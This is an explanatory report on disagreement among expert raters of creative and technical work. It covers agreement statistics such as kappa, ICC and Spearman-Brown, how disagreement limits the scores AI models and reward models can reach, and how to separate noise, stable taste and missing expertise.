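# Disagreement among expert raters and the limits it sets on measuring taste

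## How expert judgements of quality are collected and compared

In many fields, experts judge the quality of work. Editors choose among stories, reviewers among research proposals, and programmers among code changes. AI developers collect such judgements to train and test models, but the experts often disagree, and their disagreement carries over into the training and testing.

Suppose a laboratory wants a model to write better short fiction. It shows two editors a pair of stories developed from the same opening situation. One editor prefers story A for its dialogue, while the other prefers story B because A settles its conflict too early. This kind of comparison is common. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), for example, describes a test set of 500 such pairs, for which screenwriters chose the better story and wrote out their reasons. A model's score is the percentage of pairs on which its preference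 matches theirs. To score a model this way, the laboratory has to record one of its two stories as the better one. If it records A, a model that prefers B loses a point, even though a competent editor made the same choice.

### Taste, expert raters and reward models

Taste here means the ability to tell better from worse work where no test or proof settles the matter. Others use the word differently, including two 2026 benchmarks with almost the same name. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents TasteBench, a pilot study from the company Chance AI. It defines taste as telling good from bad under a written rubric of craft, coherence and fit to the brief, and the right answer is whatever the experts chose. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Taste-Bench, which is built around good decisions in long engineering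 and research tasks, and the right answer is the direction that turned out better. Two people reviewed 100 of these decisions with the outcomes in view, and on the 74 where both named a better direction, they agreed 98.6% of the time. Such high agreement is unsurprising when an outcome decides the question, but a short story has no such outcome.

Work in technical subjects can need expert judgement as well as checks against fixed criteria. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi in calling a domain creative when the people in the field, rather than fixed criteria, decide what a product is worth. Mathematics and programming are creative by this definition. In programming, for example, a compiler can reject a code change, but a person decides whether to merge it.

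An expert rater is a person with professional standing in a field who judges the quality of work in it, but studies use the word "expert" more loosely. *Rewarding Creativity* used screenwriters, whereas *RAVEL* (2026), a study of machine-written text, employed 36 "experts in writing" with at least a bachelor's degree, seven of them from engineering subjects. The consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982 and which *DesignTaste* (2026) cites as a basis for judging creativity, requires independent judgements by people familiar with the domain. Independence matters as much as familiarity because raters who confer before they vote will agree more often, and the extra agreement is not evidence about the work.

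Laboratories can commission judgements or collect existing ones. Spangher and colleagues collected 317 million existing judgements on 2.8 million texts. Some come from gatekeepers, who accept a paper or merge a code change, some from juries and editors, who pick a few winners out of a large pool, and the rest from community votes. Existing judgements reflect decisions that had real consequences. Often, however, only the final decision survives, so a notice of acceptance does not show that one reviewer objected.

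Many of these verdicts are used to train a reward model, which scores outputs. The training data is usually pairs of outputs, each with a recorded winner. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), where the outputs are websites, gives a language model an extra output that produces a single score. It then fits the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise results into one strength per item. Training pushes the chosen item's score above the rejected one's. Reinforcement learning can then train a second model to produce outputs that score highly.

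A record that holds only one judgement per item cannot show that experts disagreed, so teams usually resolve disagreements beforehand. Wu and colleagues take the majority vote of three experts and keep a pair only if at least 60% of the raters agree. With three raters and two options, at least two raters always agree, so this rule removes nothing. However, they also store the share of raters who agreed on each label. *RAVEL* averages two scores and presents this as a way to preserve the diversity of human judgements, but the average hides disagreement, since a 3 and a 9 give the same result as two 6s. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) goes furthest, using a language model to merge three annotators' comments on each piece of creative writing and resolve the conflicts between them. A reward model trained on the merged comments therefore cannot learn where the annotators disagreed.

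### What each form of judgement loses

Raters can give a work a score, pass or fail it, or compare it with another work. A score provides the most information because it records both how good a work is and how much better or worse it is than others. Wu and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1 on which anything up to 0.3 is a clear fail, 0.4 to 0.6 is competent but generic, and 0.85 upwards is exemplary. However, raters use scales differently, so one editor's 7 may be another's 9 even if the two would put every story in the same order. Written descriptions of the scale points reduce this difference but seldom eliminate it.

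Many professional decisions end in a pass-or-fail verdict. This format avoids the problem of how raters use a scale but introduces the problem of where they set the threshold. Two editors who rank a hundred stories identically will still disagree about every story that falls between their cut-offs. Pass-or-fail verdicts also don't distinguish a barely acceptable story from an outstanding one.

A pairwise comparison asks only which of two items is better, so raters need no scale or threshold. Wu and colleagues make it their main task because it matches how craft experts often settle close calls. It doesn't record how much better the winner is, or whether the winner is any good. A graded preference ("much better", "slightly better") records some of the difference. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) used a five-level preference scale on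 30 pairs of texts. In a separate exercise, three annotators each scored the same 100 texts from 1 to 5. Only one annotator saw each of the 30 pairs, so the comparisons do not measure agreement between readers.

The order of presentation can also affect the results of comparisons. In the TasteBench pilot of 250 pairs, the preferred item came first 95.6% of the time because of how the team had built the pairs. A program that always chose the first item would have scored 95.6% without assessing quality. Shuffling the order within each pair fixes this.

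### Agreement between raters, and agreement by chance

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of items on which two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict. The pair is a pair of raters, so the measure works for scores and pass-or-fail verdicts as well as comparisons. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three annotators judged pairs of machine-written stories, and agreement between any two annotators ranged from 76.8% to 84.8%. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so these figures are less impressive than they look.

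Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and it can fall below 0. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two raters. The table shows two invented batches of 100 stories, each story marked good or weak by the same two editors.

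| | Evenly mixed batch | Mostly good batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both editors: good | 40 | 75 |
| First good, second weak | 10 | 10 |
| First weak, second good | 10 | 10 |
| Both editors: weak | 40 | 5 |
| Pairwise agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the evenly mixed batch, each editor calls 50 stories good. By chance, both would say "good" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of stories and "weak" on another 25%, so expected agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the mostly good batch, each editor calls 85 stories good, so expected agreement rises to 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.22.

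The editors disagree no more often in the second batch than in the first. Whether the lower kappa is misleading depends on how the magazine uses the ratings. In the mostly good batch, each editor marks 15 stories as weak, but they agree on only 5 of them. In the mixed batch, each marks 50 and they agree on 40. The kappa of 0.22 is a fair warning for a magazine that wants to weed out poor submissions, while the raw agreement rate of 80% is closer to what a magazine that accepts nearly everything needs to know.

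The same thing happened when two veterinary eye specialists judged whether dogs were fit for breeding. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) reanalysed their verdicts in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. On the left eyes, the specialists agreed in 53 of 60 cases, or 88%, yet kappa was 0.18 because almost every eye passed. When the researchers kept the 53 agreements but spread them evenly between pass and fail, kappa rose to 0.77. They warn against comparing kappas from studies with different mixes of verdicts. They also call the verbal grades that often accompany kappa somewhat arbitrary. A kappa of 0.18 is "slight" agreement on one published scale and "poor" on two others. Using a larger panel does not help, since the problem affects all kappa-like measures, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* points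 out.

When pairs are shown in shuffled order, each position wins about half the time, so expected chance agreement is near 50% and kappa is roughly twice the observed agreement minus one. On that assumption, the agreement range in *Rubric Curriculum RL* corresponds to kappas between about 0.54 and 0.70. Without shuffling, the correction for chance works badly if raters favour one position. Two raters who each chose the first position 95.6% of the time would agree on about 92% of pairs by chance, which leaves very little room for agreement beyond chance.

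No correction for chance agreement accounts for how hard the items are to judge. The experts in the TasteBench pilot agreed on every pair of book, brand and technical items, which Wu and colleagues attributed to the pairs being easy. An agreement figure applies to particular raters judging particular items, and it may not hold for harder comparisons.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters, allows for items that a rater skipped, and can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The effect in the table also applies to alpha, which comes to 0.60 and 0.22, the same values as kappa.

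Some studies also report a correlation, which measures how closely raters' scores rise and fall together. If one editor always scores two points below another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. *RAVEL* reports a kappa of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.87 for the same raters, but only the kappa measures agreement.

### One rater and the average of a panel

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It divides the variation in the scores into differences between items, differences in how severe the raters are, and a remainder. Single-rater reliability is the share of variance in one rater's scores that reflects differences between items shared by all raters:

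single-rater ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remainder)

This version, written ICC(2,1), is used when the raters represent a larger pool of possible raters. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* compares it with two others. ICC(1,1) assumes that no rater is systematically harsh or lenient, and ICC(3,1) applies when the raters in the study are the only ones of interest. In that study's test data, the ICC for single scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.77 depending on the essay topic, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure for agreement among essay raters.

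If each editor reads each story only once, the remainder combines the editor's mood that day with any lasting fondness for a certain kind of story, and the ICC cannot separate them. Spangher and colleagues likewise put noise and personal preference into a single term of their model. A low ICC therefore does not show why editors disagree. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats disagreement in creative evaluation as structural rather than as annotation noise, but that claim needs evidence other than the agreement figure.

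When a study averages the scores of a panel, individual departures partly cancel out. Panel reliability is the same share of variance, worked out for the average of k raters:

panel ICC = item variance / (item variance + (rater variance + remainder) / k)

Averaging ratings across a panel leaves the variance between items unchanged and divides the remaining variance by the number of raters. Li, Nayak and Coler (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, give an extreme example, with lay listeners rather than experts. They had 66 people rate how sarcastic synthetic utterances sounded. The same ratings gave an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.15 for one listener and 0.92 for the average. If items account for 15% of the variance in individual ratings, dividing the other 85% by 66 leaves about 1.3%, and 15 / (15 + 1.3) is 0.92.

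In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers appraised medical guidelines. The ICC for their average was 0.91, practically the same as the listeners' 0.92, but for a single reviewer it was 0.73. One reviewer's score is a decent guide to the shared judgement, while one listener's is a very poor one. The panel figures alone hide this difference in how well the two groups agreed.

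Careful studies report agreement both for a single rater and for the average of all raters, as *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses* does for its three evaluators. Others don't state which figure they report. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, when they gathered published agreement figures for dozens of criteria in writing, humour, news and peer review. A language-model agent did the searching, and a second pass checked each citation. The researchers used the single-rater figure wherever a study gave one. But one paper on the authenticity of stand-up comedians reported ICCs between 0.86 and 0.97, based on up to 158 viewers, without stating which kind they were. The researchers suspect these are averages, in which case two viewers picked at random may agree far less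 than 0.86 suggests.

The choice between the two figures also affects how to read a model's results, because the highest score any model could reach against a given set of expert judgements (the ceiling) can differ a great deal between them. The single-rater figure applies when a model is meant to predict one editor's next verdict, and the panel figure applies when it is meant to predict the mean of a panel.

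## How disagreement limits the score a model can reach

Disagreement among experts limits the score a model can reach, but the limit is usually higher than the rate at which the experts agree. If two editors agree on only 62% of story pairs, a model may still match an editor on more than 62% of them. Researchers have long assumed otherwise. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of human and machine labels for tweets, took as its main hypothesis that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound for a classifier. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found the same belief in journal articles, university lectures and textbook authors' slides, and used simulations to show that it is false. The limit also depends on what the model has to match: an expert picked at random, the average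 of a panel, or one particular expert whose earlier verdicts the model has learned from.

### An expert picked at random

Suppose a laboratory tests a model on a pair of stories by comparing its choice with that of one editor picked at random from a large pool. If 75% of the editors prefer story A, a model that names A will match the editor 75% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing which editor the laboratory picked. The best possible model therefore names the majority choice on every pair.

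Two editors from this pool both prefer A in 56.25% of cases (0.75 × 0.75) and both prefer B in another 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25), so they agree 62.5% of the time. A model that always picks the majority view can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, because any one expert may hold the minority view.

Many studies publish only the average pairwise agreement, written *a* here, and not the split on every pair. The average is still enough to put bounds on the ceiling. Let *p* be the share of experts who make the majority choice on a pair, and let *d* = *p* − 1/2 be the distance from an even split. The chance that two random experts agree on that pair is

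p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2d²

and the chance that the majority choice matches one random expert is 1/2 + d. Across all pairs, *a* therefore fixes the mean of d² at (a − 1/2)/2, but the mean of d can still vary. It is at least twice the mean of d², because d never exceeds 1/2. It is at most the square root of the mean of d², because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. This gives a range for the ceiling:

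a ≤ ceiling ≤ 1/2 + √((a − 1/2) / 2)

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, asked 20 designers to compare the same pairs of interface designs and found a pairwise agreement of 0.624. Applied to that figure, the formula gives a ceiling between 62.4% and 74.9%, a range the paper itself does not report. The calculation assumes that every comparison has two possible outcomes, that the experts are drawn independently from a large pool, and that the model knows what the majority prefers but not whose verdict it has to match. For these 20 designers alone, the range is slightly higher, 64.3% to 76.7%, because each designer's own vote counts toward the majority.

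At an agreement rate of 62.4%, the ceiling is lowest when experts are unanimous on 24.8% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 75.2%. Any answer on a split pair matches half the experts, so the model can score at most 24.8 + 37.6 = 62.4%. The ceiling is highest, at 74.9%, when every pair is equally contested, with 74.9% of experts on one side and 25.1% on the other. The agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but a team that has kept the individual votes can find out where its data lie between them.

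The range of possible ceilings narrows as agreement between raters approaches 100%. *MKA* (2026), which compares an automated grader's pass-or-fail verdicts with those of human raters, calls the 99.8% agreement between humans a ceiling. The formula puts the ceiling between 99.8% and 99.9%, so treating agreement as the ceiling is a harmless mistake there. The mistake matters much more for taste, where agreement is often low.

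### What happens when the model is imperfect

Richie and colleagues tested the argument with two simulated annotators that sorted items into two classes. Both were more likely to choose the positive class when an item had a higher value on a single variable, but each choice was partly random. They trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 items, half labelled by each annotator, and tested it on 100 items that both had labelled. Over 100 runs, the average kappa was about 0.35 between the model and an annotator, compared with 0.16 between the two annotators.

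They then gave the annotators different thresholds for the positive class. This increased the model's lead because it learned a threshold between the annotators' two, closer to each of them than they were to each other. The model also kept its lead in a more realistic setting, where the annotators reached a kappa of 0.61, had slightly different thresholds, and used a second variable that the model did not have. When that variable carried more weight, the annotators sometimes agreed better with each other than with the model. Even a model that judges consistently can fall short of the experts' agreement rate if it misses much of what they notice in a story.

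Exceeding the agreement rate is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, a third answer always agrees with one of them, even if it is random. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found this effect in several datasets. In one of them, people and the language model Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether one sentence follows from another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority answer and the model's, so the model appeared to do at least as well as a person. On the 58% of items where the people were unanimous, the model's alpha with them was only 0.83. The people's own alpha on these items is 1 because the items were selected for unanimity, so the gap of 0.17 exaggerates their advantage. Still, the model missed some answers that all the people agreed on, which the overall alpha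 did not show. The paper recommends reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement.

### Scores from one expert

When experts give scores, researchers usually measure a model by how well its scores correlate with theirs. To find the ceiling on this correlation, we assume that each expert's score is the shared quality of the work, meaning the average score the whole pool of experts would give it, plus that expert's personal departure from the average. We also assume that the departures are unrelated to the shared quality and to one another.

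A perfect predictor of shared quality then accounts for a share of the variance in one expert's scores equal to the single-rater reliability, *r*. Since a squared correlation is the share of variance that one quantity accounts for in another, the predictor's correlation with one expert is √r. This is a special case of the attenuation formula of the psychologist Charles Spearman:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

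If one expert's ratings have reliability r, a perfect model's observed correlation with that expert is √r, because the true correlation and the model's reliability are both 1. Two experts each have reliability r, so their observed correlation with each other is r. If r is 0.25, two experts correlate at 0.25, while a perfect model would correlate at 0.50 with either of them.

An expert's overall harshness does not affect a correlation, so it should not affect the reliability used in this formula either. In *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?*, Dumas, Acar and colleagues call this kind of reliability "consistency" and warn that it is not enough when a cut-off determines who qualifies for a programme.

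### The average of a panel

Panel reliability, *R*, depends only on r and on the number of experts, *k*. Since personal departures make up the other 1 − r of the variance in one expert's scores, it is

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. The ceiling for a model's correlation with the panel's average is √R, by the same reasoning as for one expert. The table applies both formulas to the 20 designers, whose alpha was 0.248. Each verdict counts as 1 or 0, so the panel's average is the share of votes for one design. The final column shows the correlation that one further designer would have with the panel's average, √(r × R).

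| Experts in the panel | Panel reliability | Perfect model and panel average | One further expert and panel average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 28 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

These figures are also calculations, not findings of the study. They treat alpha as the reliability of a single rater, which is a close approximation for two-option verdicts, and assume that added designers would resemble the original ones and judge independently. Under these assumptions, a panel of 20 designers has a reliability of 0.87, and reaching 0.90 takes 28. With three designers, the number Wu and colleagues used for TasteBench, half the variance in the panel's average would come from who happened to be on it. Adding experts makes the average more repeatable but does not remove a bias they share.

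The formula can also estimate a single judge's reliability from a panel's. Dumas and colleagues report a reliability of 0.844 for five trained judges who rated the originality of children's answers, which implies about 0.52 for a single judge. A perfect model would therefore correlate at about 0.92 with the five-judge average but only about 0.72 with one judge.

Few studies have enough raters to check these predictions. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used an archive in which about 80 trained raters had scored 140 speeches in English, most by learners. For fluency, the panel reliability was 0.979, which implies a single-rater reliability of 0.371. The formulas predict that one rater will correlate with the consensus at √(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60. The measured value was 0.62, and two raters correlated with each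 other at 0.39 on average. The predictions were close, at least for a skill the raters were trained to score.

Uehara's scoring program correlated with the consensus at 0.82, higher than 81% of the individual raters did. The "single-human ceiling" in the paper's title is the 0.62 that a typical rater reaches. A model can exceed 0.62 and still have room to improve, since a perfect model would reach √0.979, or about 0.99.

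Smaller panels lower the maximum score a model can reach. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) examines how safe streets look in photographs. Each image had an average of 7.4 ratings, and the reliability of a single rating was 0.138, so no model could correlate above about 0.74 with the images' mean ratings. The study's model reached 0.26, roughly 35% of that maximum, so disagreement among raters doesn't explain most of its shortfall.

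Omitting the square root makes the ceiling too low. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) rightly separates one rater's agreement with the others from the reliability of the whole panel's average, but it uses the panel reliability, rather than its square root, as the upper bound on a model's correlation with the average. For a panel with a reliability of 0.50, this sets the limit at 0.50, when a perfect model could reach 0.71.

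### One particular expert

The ceiling for a random expert applies when the model has no information about whose verdict it has to match. A model trained on one editor's past choices can follow that editor's preferences even where most other editors disagree. The editor's own consistency then limits the model's score, rather than disagreement among editors, because no model can reliably predict a choice that the editor would make differently on another day.

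The majority-choice formula also applies to a single editor, using their agreement with their own earlier verdicts instead of agreement between editors. If an editor repeats 80% of their choices when judging the same pairs again, a personal model could match between 80% and 88.7% of them. This assumes that the editor judges afresh the second time rather than remembering the first answer. Richie and colleagues note that the two annotators with identical tendencies in their simulation could equally be one person labelling the test items twice. A model can therefore score higher than an editor's self-agreement, just as it can score higher than agreement between people.

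*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* suggests that the ceiling is often higher for a model that predicts one person's judgments than for one that predicts a group's. Its annotators agreed with themselves more than with one another in every dataset except the Spanish one, where many annotations were of low quality. But labelling a tweet's sentiment is simpler than judging a story, so an editor's consistency has to be measured on stories.

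A personal ceiling can exceed the agreement between experts, as a medical example shows. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that sort recordings of brain activity into normal and abnormal. Earlier studies had found that human readers agree on 82% to 88% of such recordings, but models exceeded this supposed ceiling on a dataset labelled by a single team. A model can learn to replicate one team's judgement, which improves its score on that team's labels without necessarily making it better at recognising abnormal recordings.

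The personal ceiling for the designers in *DesignPref* is unknown because each designer judged each pair only once, though Peng and colleagues noticed designers changing their answers while deciding. The best models trained on one designer's choices matched 60.2% of that designer's choices on new pairs, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on all the designers' choices. Both scores are below 62.4%, the lowest possible ceiling for a model without information about the individual designer, so disagreement between designers can't explain why these models score so low.

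### Claims of human-level judging

Claims that a model judges as well as people often compare scores with different upper limits. The most common mistake is to compare the model with a panel's average but the people with one another. The average is less noisy than one person's scores, so the model can reach a higher level of agreement with it.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had three people and five language models score the same answers to everyday questions in Indian languages. On whether an answer met the requirements of its task, two people's scores correlated at 0.474, and the models' scores correlated with individual people's at 0.418. When the researchers compared the models with the average of the three people, the correlation rose to 0.519, which would put the models above the human level. The Spearman-Brown and attenuation formulas predict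 this rise from the averaging alone. To compare people and models on the same basis, the researchers set one person aside and measured both that person and the model against the average of the other two. On this test, the models came close to the human level for task requirements but stayed well below it for more subjective qualities.

In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual writing and translation, the average of three language-model judges correlated at 0.78 with the average of three people. The paper describes this as at least as high as the agreement among the people themselves, about 0.71, but that figure is the correlation between two individuals, so the two aren't comparable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the averages of two such three-person panels would correlate at about 0.88. A single model and a single person correlated at only about 0.65, which is also below the 0.71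 between two people. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) likewise compares a model's correlation with the average of 16 experts to the correlations between pairs of experts. It would be fairer to compare the model's correlation with how well each expert correlates with the average of the other 15.

Even a matched comparison can mislead readers who take the agreement between experts as the highest score a model can reach. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, an automated grader agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, "only 5% below" the 71% agreement between experts. If each comparison has two possible outcomes, the highest agreement with experts that any grader could reach is between 71% and 82%, so this grader is 5 to 16 points below the maximum.

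In *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, Jiang and Ng describe a program that reviews research papers. On 147 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, its scores correlated with one human reviewer's at 0.42, while two human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.41. They conclude that the program is approaching human-level performance. The comparison is fair, but it sets human level at the performance of one reviewer. A perfect predictor of the reviewers' shared judgement would correlate with one reviewer's scores at about √0.41 = 0.64. The program also could not replace a panel. Its 0.42 implies a correlation of about 0.66 with the shared judgement, while the average of three reviewers would reach about 0.82 if their errors are independent. Running the program three times would add little if it repeats the same errors.

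## How to tell noise, differences of taste and missing expertise apart

How often editors disagree limits how well a model can match an editor picked at random, whatever the cause of the disagreement. But a laboratory that wants to do something about the disagreement has to know its cause. The disagreement between the two editors over stories A and B is noise if one of them read carelessly and would choose differently tomorrow. It is a stable difference of taste if both would choose the same way again, because one values dialogue and the other wants the conflict to stay open. It comes from missing expertise if one editor doesn't know something relevant to the judgement, such as that story A copies its plot from a well-known folk tale.

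More readings average out noise, but they don't remove a stable difference in taste, so the laboratory has to decide whose taste the model should learn. If the raters lack expertise, the laboratory needs better-informed raters.

### Hume's true judge

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described all three causes in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He thought that beauty lies in the reader's feelings rather than in the work, but that some readers' verdicts deserve more weight than others. His true judge has good sense, a fine perception of detail, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Hume took the joint verdict of such judges as the standard of taste, and thought a critic who lacks one of these qualities can be wrong. He also recognized noise, and advised critics to read a work more than once because a first reading involves "a flutter or hurry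 of thought".

Even true judges can differ because of their temperaments or the customs of their time and country. Hume's example is a man who prefers Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Hume called such differences "blameless on both sides" and saw no way to settle them.

Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* to show that some people perceive more than others. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the others laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Judgments about most stories can't be checked against a physical fact like this. An old objection to Hume is therefore that his standard is circular, because we recognise good judges by the good works they admire. The objection is weaker if a laboratory can establish a rater's knowledge and practice without looking at the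 rater's verdicts.

### Four parts of a score

A score can be split into four parts:

score = shared quality + rater severity + lasting rater-by-item difference + remainder

The intraclass correlation separates shared quality (differences between items) from severity (differences between raters), but it combines the other two parts of a rating. One is the rater's lasting response to a particular item, beyond their usual severity. The other is the remainder, which changes when the same rater judges the item again. For example, a story worth 6 to the whole pool of raters might get 7 from an editor who usually marks a point low, loves its dialogue (plus three) and is tired that day (minus one).

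Suppose each editor reads each story once, and shared quality accounts for 40 units of the variance in scores, severity for 10 and everything else for 50. Those 50 units could be entirely lasting taste or entirely passing mood, and a single reading can't show which. A second reading can separate them, because quality, severity and lasting taste contribute equally to both of an editor's scores for a story. If the covariance between the two readings (a measure of how far they vary together) is 85, lasting taste accounts for 85 − 40 − 10 = 35 units and whatever changes between readings accounts for the other 15.

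Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out a similar split for labels, adding a term for item difficulty. They warn that the parts can be hard to separate when a study has few raters or few repeated judgements.

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call severity "level noise", the lasting difference "stable pattern noise" and the remainder "occasion noise". They count all three as noise because they write mainly about decisions such as prison sentences and insurance premiums, which should not depend on who handles the case. They exempt matters of taste, where they accept that differences may remain unresolved. This report uses "noise" more narrowly, to mean only the remainder.

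*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, and avoids "disagreement" because it implies that two views cannot both hold. Plank counts slips of attention as errors, not variation, but describes separating the two as an open challenge. An editor's lasting fondness for dialogue could therefore be called either stable pattern noise or human label variation. Splitting the variance measures the size of that preference but doesn't determine which term fits.

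### What each explanation predicts

No single test identifies the cause of a disagreement, but the three explanations make different predictions.

| Test | Noise | Stable difference | Missing expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater judges again after a delay | The verdict often changes | The verdict usually holds | Guesses change, but mistaken rules of thumb hold |
| Look for camps | Raters don't side with the same colleagues on new items | Raters may side with the same colleagues on new items | Camps may follow training or knowledge |
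| Compare raters of graded expertise | Disagreement falls only if experts are more consistent | Disagreement persists among the most expert | Disagreement falls as expertise rises |
| Supply the missing information | No more change than on a plain retest | Verdicts hold | Verdicts converge |
| Check against a later outcome | Neither rater is reliably right | Neither side does consistently better | Informed raters do better |

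Missing expertise is the hardest of the three to detect. A rater who knows nothing about folk tales may guess, which looks like noise, or may always reward a familiar plot, which looks like taste. Detecting it therefore requires at least one other test besides a retest.

### Judging the same work again

Suppose one editor picks story A with probability p, another picks it with probability q, and every reading is independent. The two disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). An editor who reads the pair twice makes two different choices with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two self-disagreements from the disagreement between the editors leaves (p − q)², which is zero if both editors lean the same way to the same degree. Averaged over many pairs, this gives

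disagreement between raters = average disagreement with oneself + lasting part

At each of two invented magazines, *Harbour* and *Lantern*, two editors compare 100 pairs of stories in shuffled order, then judge all the pairs again some weeks later.

| | *Harbour* | *Lantern* |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the editors | 70% | 70% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agreement of each editor with their own earlier choices | 97% | 70% |
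| Disagreement between the editors | 30% | 30% |
| Noise | 3 points | 30 points |
| Lasting part | 27 points | 0 points |

Before the retest, the two datasets look equally reliable. Afterwards, the two *Harbour* editors turn out to have stable but different preferences, so further readings by them would change very little. At *Lantern*, each editor agrees with the other exactly as often as with their own earlier verdict, so there is no evidence that their tastes differ. Repeated readings there would gradually reveal which story both editors tend to prefer. The personal ceiling from the previous section also differs. A model of one editor could match 97% to 98.5% of that editor's choices at *Harbour*, but only 70% to 81.6% at *Lantern*.

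The editors at *Lantern* may have had to choose between stories of almost equal quality, so the diagnosis doesn't mean that they are careless. A smaller gap would be harder to interpret. With 100 pairs, the standard error of a 70% agreement rate is about 4.6 percentage points, so a lasting part of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

If the delay is so short that editors remember and repeat their first answers, noise can be mistaken for taste, while a delay of years can make a real change of taste look like noise. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers in computational linguistics and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Fifteen of these did not give enough information to work out the delay. Two studies had compared different delays, and in both, consistency fell as the delay grew.

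Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own retest with 16 crowdworkers, who labelled 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The tasks included spotting offensive language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The workers agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with one another 66.7% of the time. By the subtraction above, about three-quarters of the disagreement between two workers would have appeared even if both labels had come from the same person. The workers were not experts, and the researchers picked texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so the proportion may not hold for editors. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) shows a similar pattern in ratings of photographs. Five annotators' repeated ratings correlated with their earlier ones at 0.788, while different annotators' ratings correlated at 0.673.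 If these correlations are treated as shares of variance, roughly two-thirds of the disagreement between two annotators is noise.

### How consistent experts are

Wine suits retesting because organisers can serve the same wine again without the judges knowing. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, did this with 65 to 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four received 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

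Changes in taste can't explain these results, because the identical samples came in the same round of tasting, but fatigue might. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that judges at the state fair could face 150 or more wines in a day, and that the organisers planned to cut this to as few as 75. They also planned to use the data to remove judges who were inconsistent year after year. An expert's consistency depends partly on working conditions, so a laboratory that asks editors to compare 150 pairs in a day may be measuring their stamina.

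Judges must also be able to tell items apart, since a judge who gives every wine 85 points is perfectly consistent. A UC Davis research summary describes a more reassuring study, in which most judges scored consistently and gave different wines widely different scores. Hodgson's figures therefore don't generalize to all wine experts, let alone to experts in other fields.

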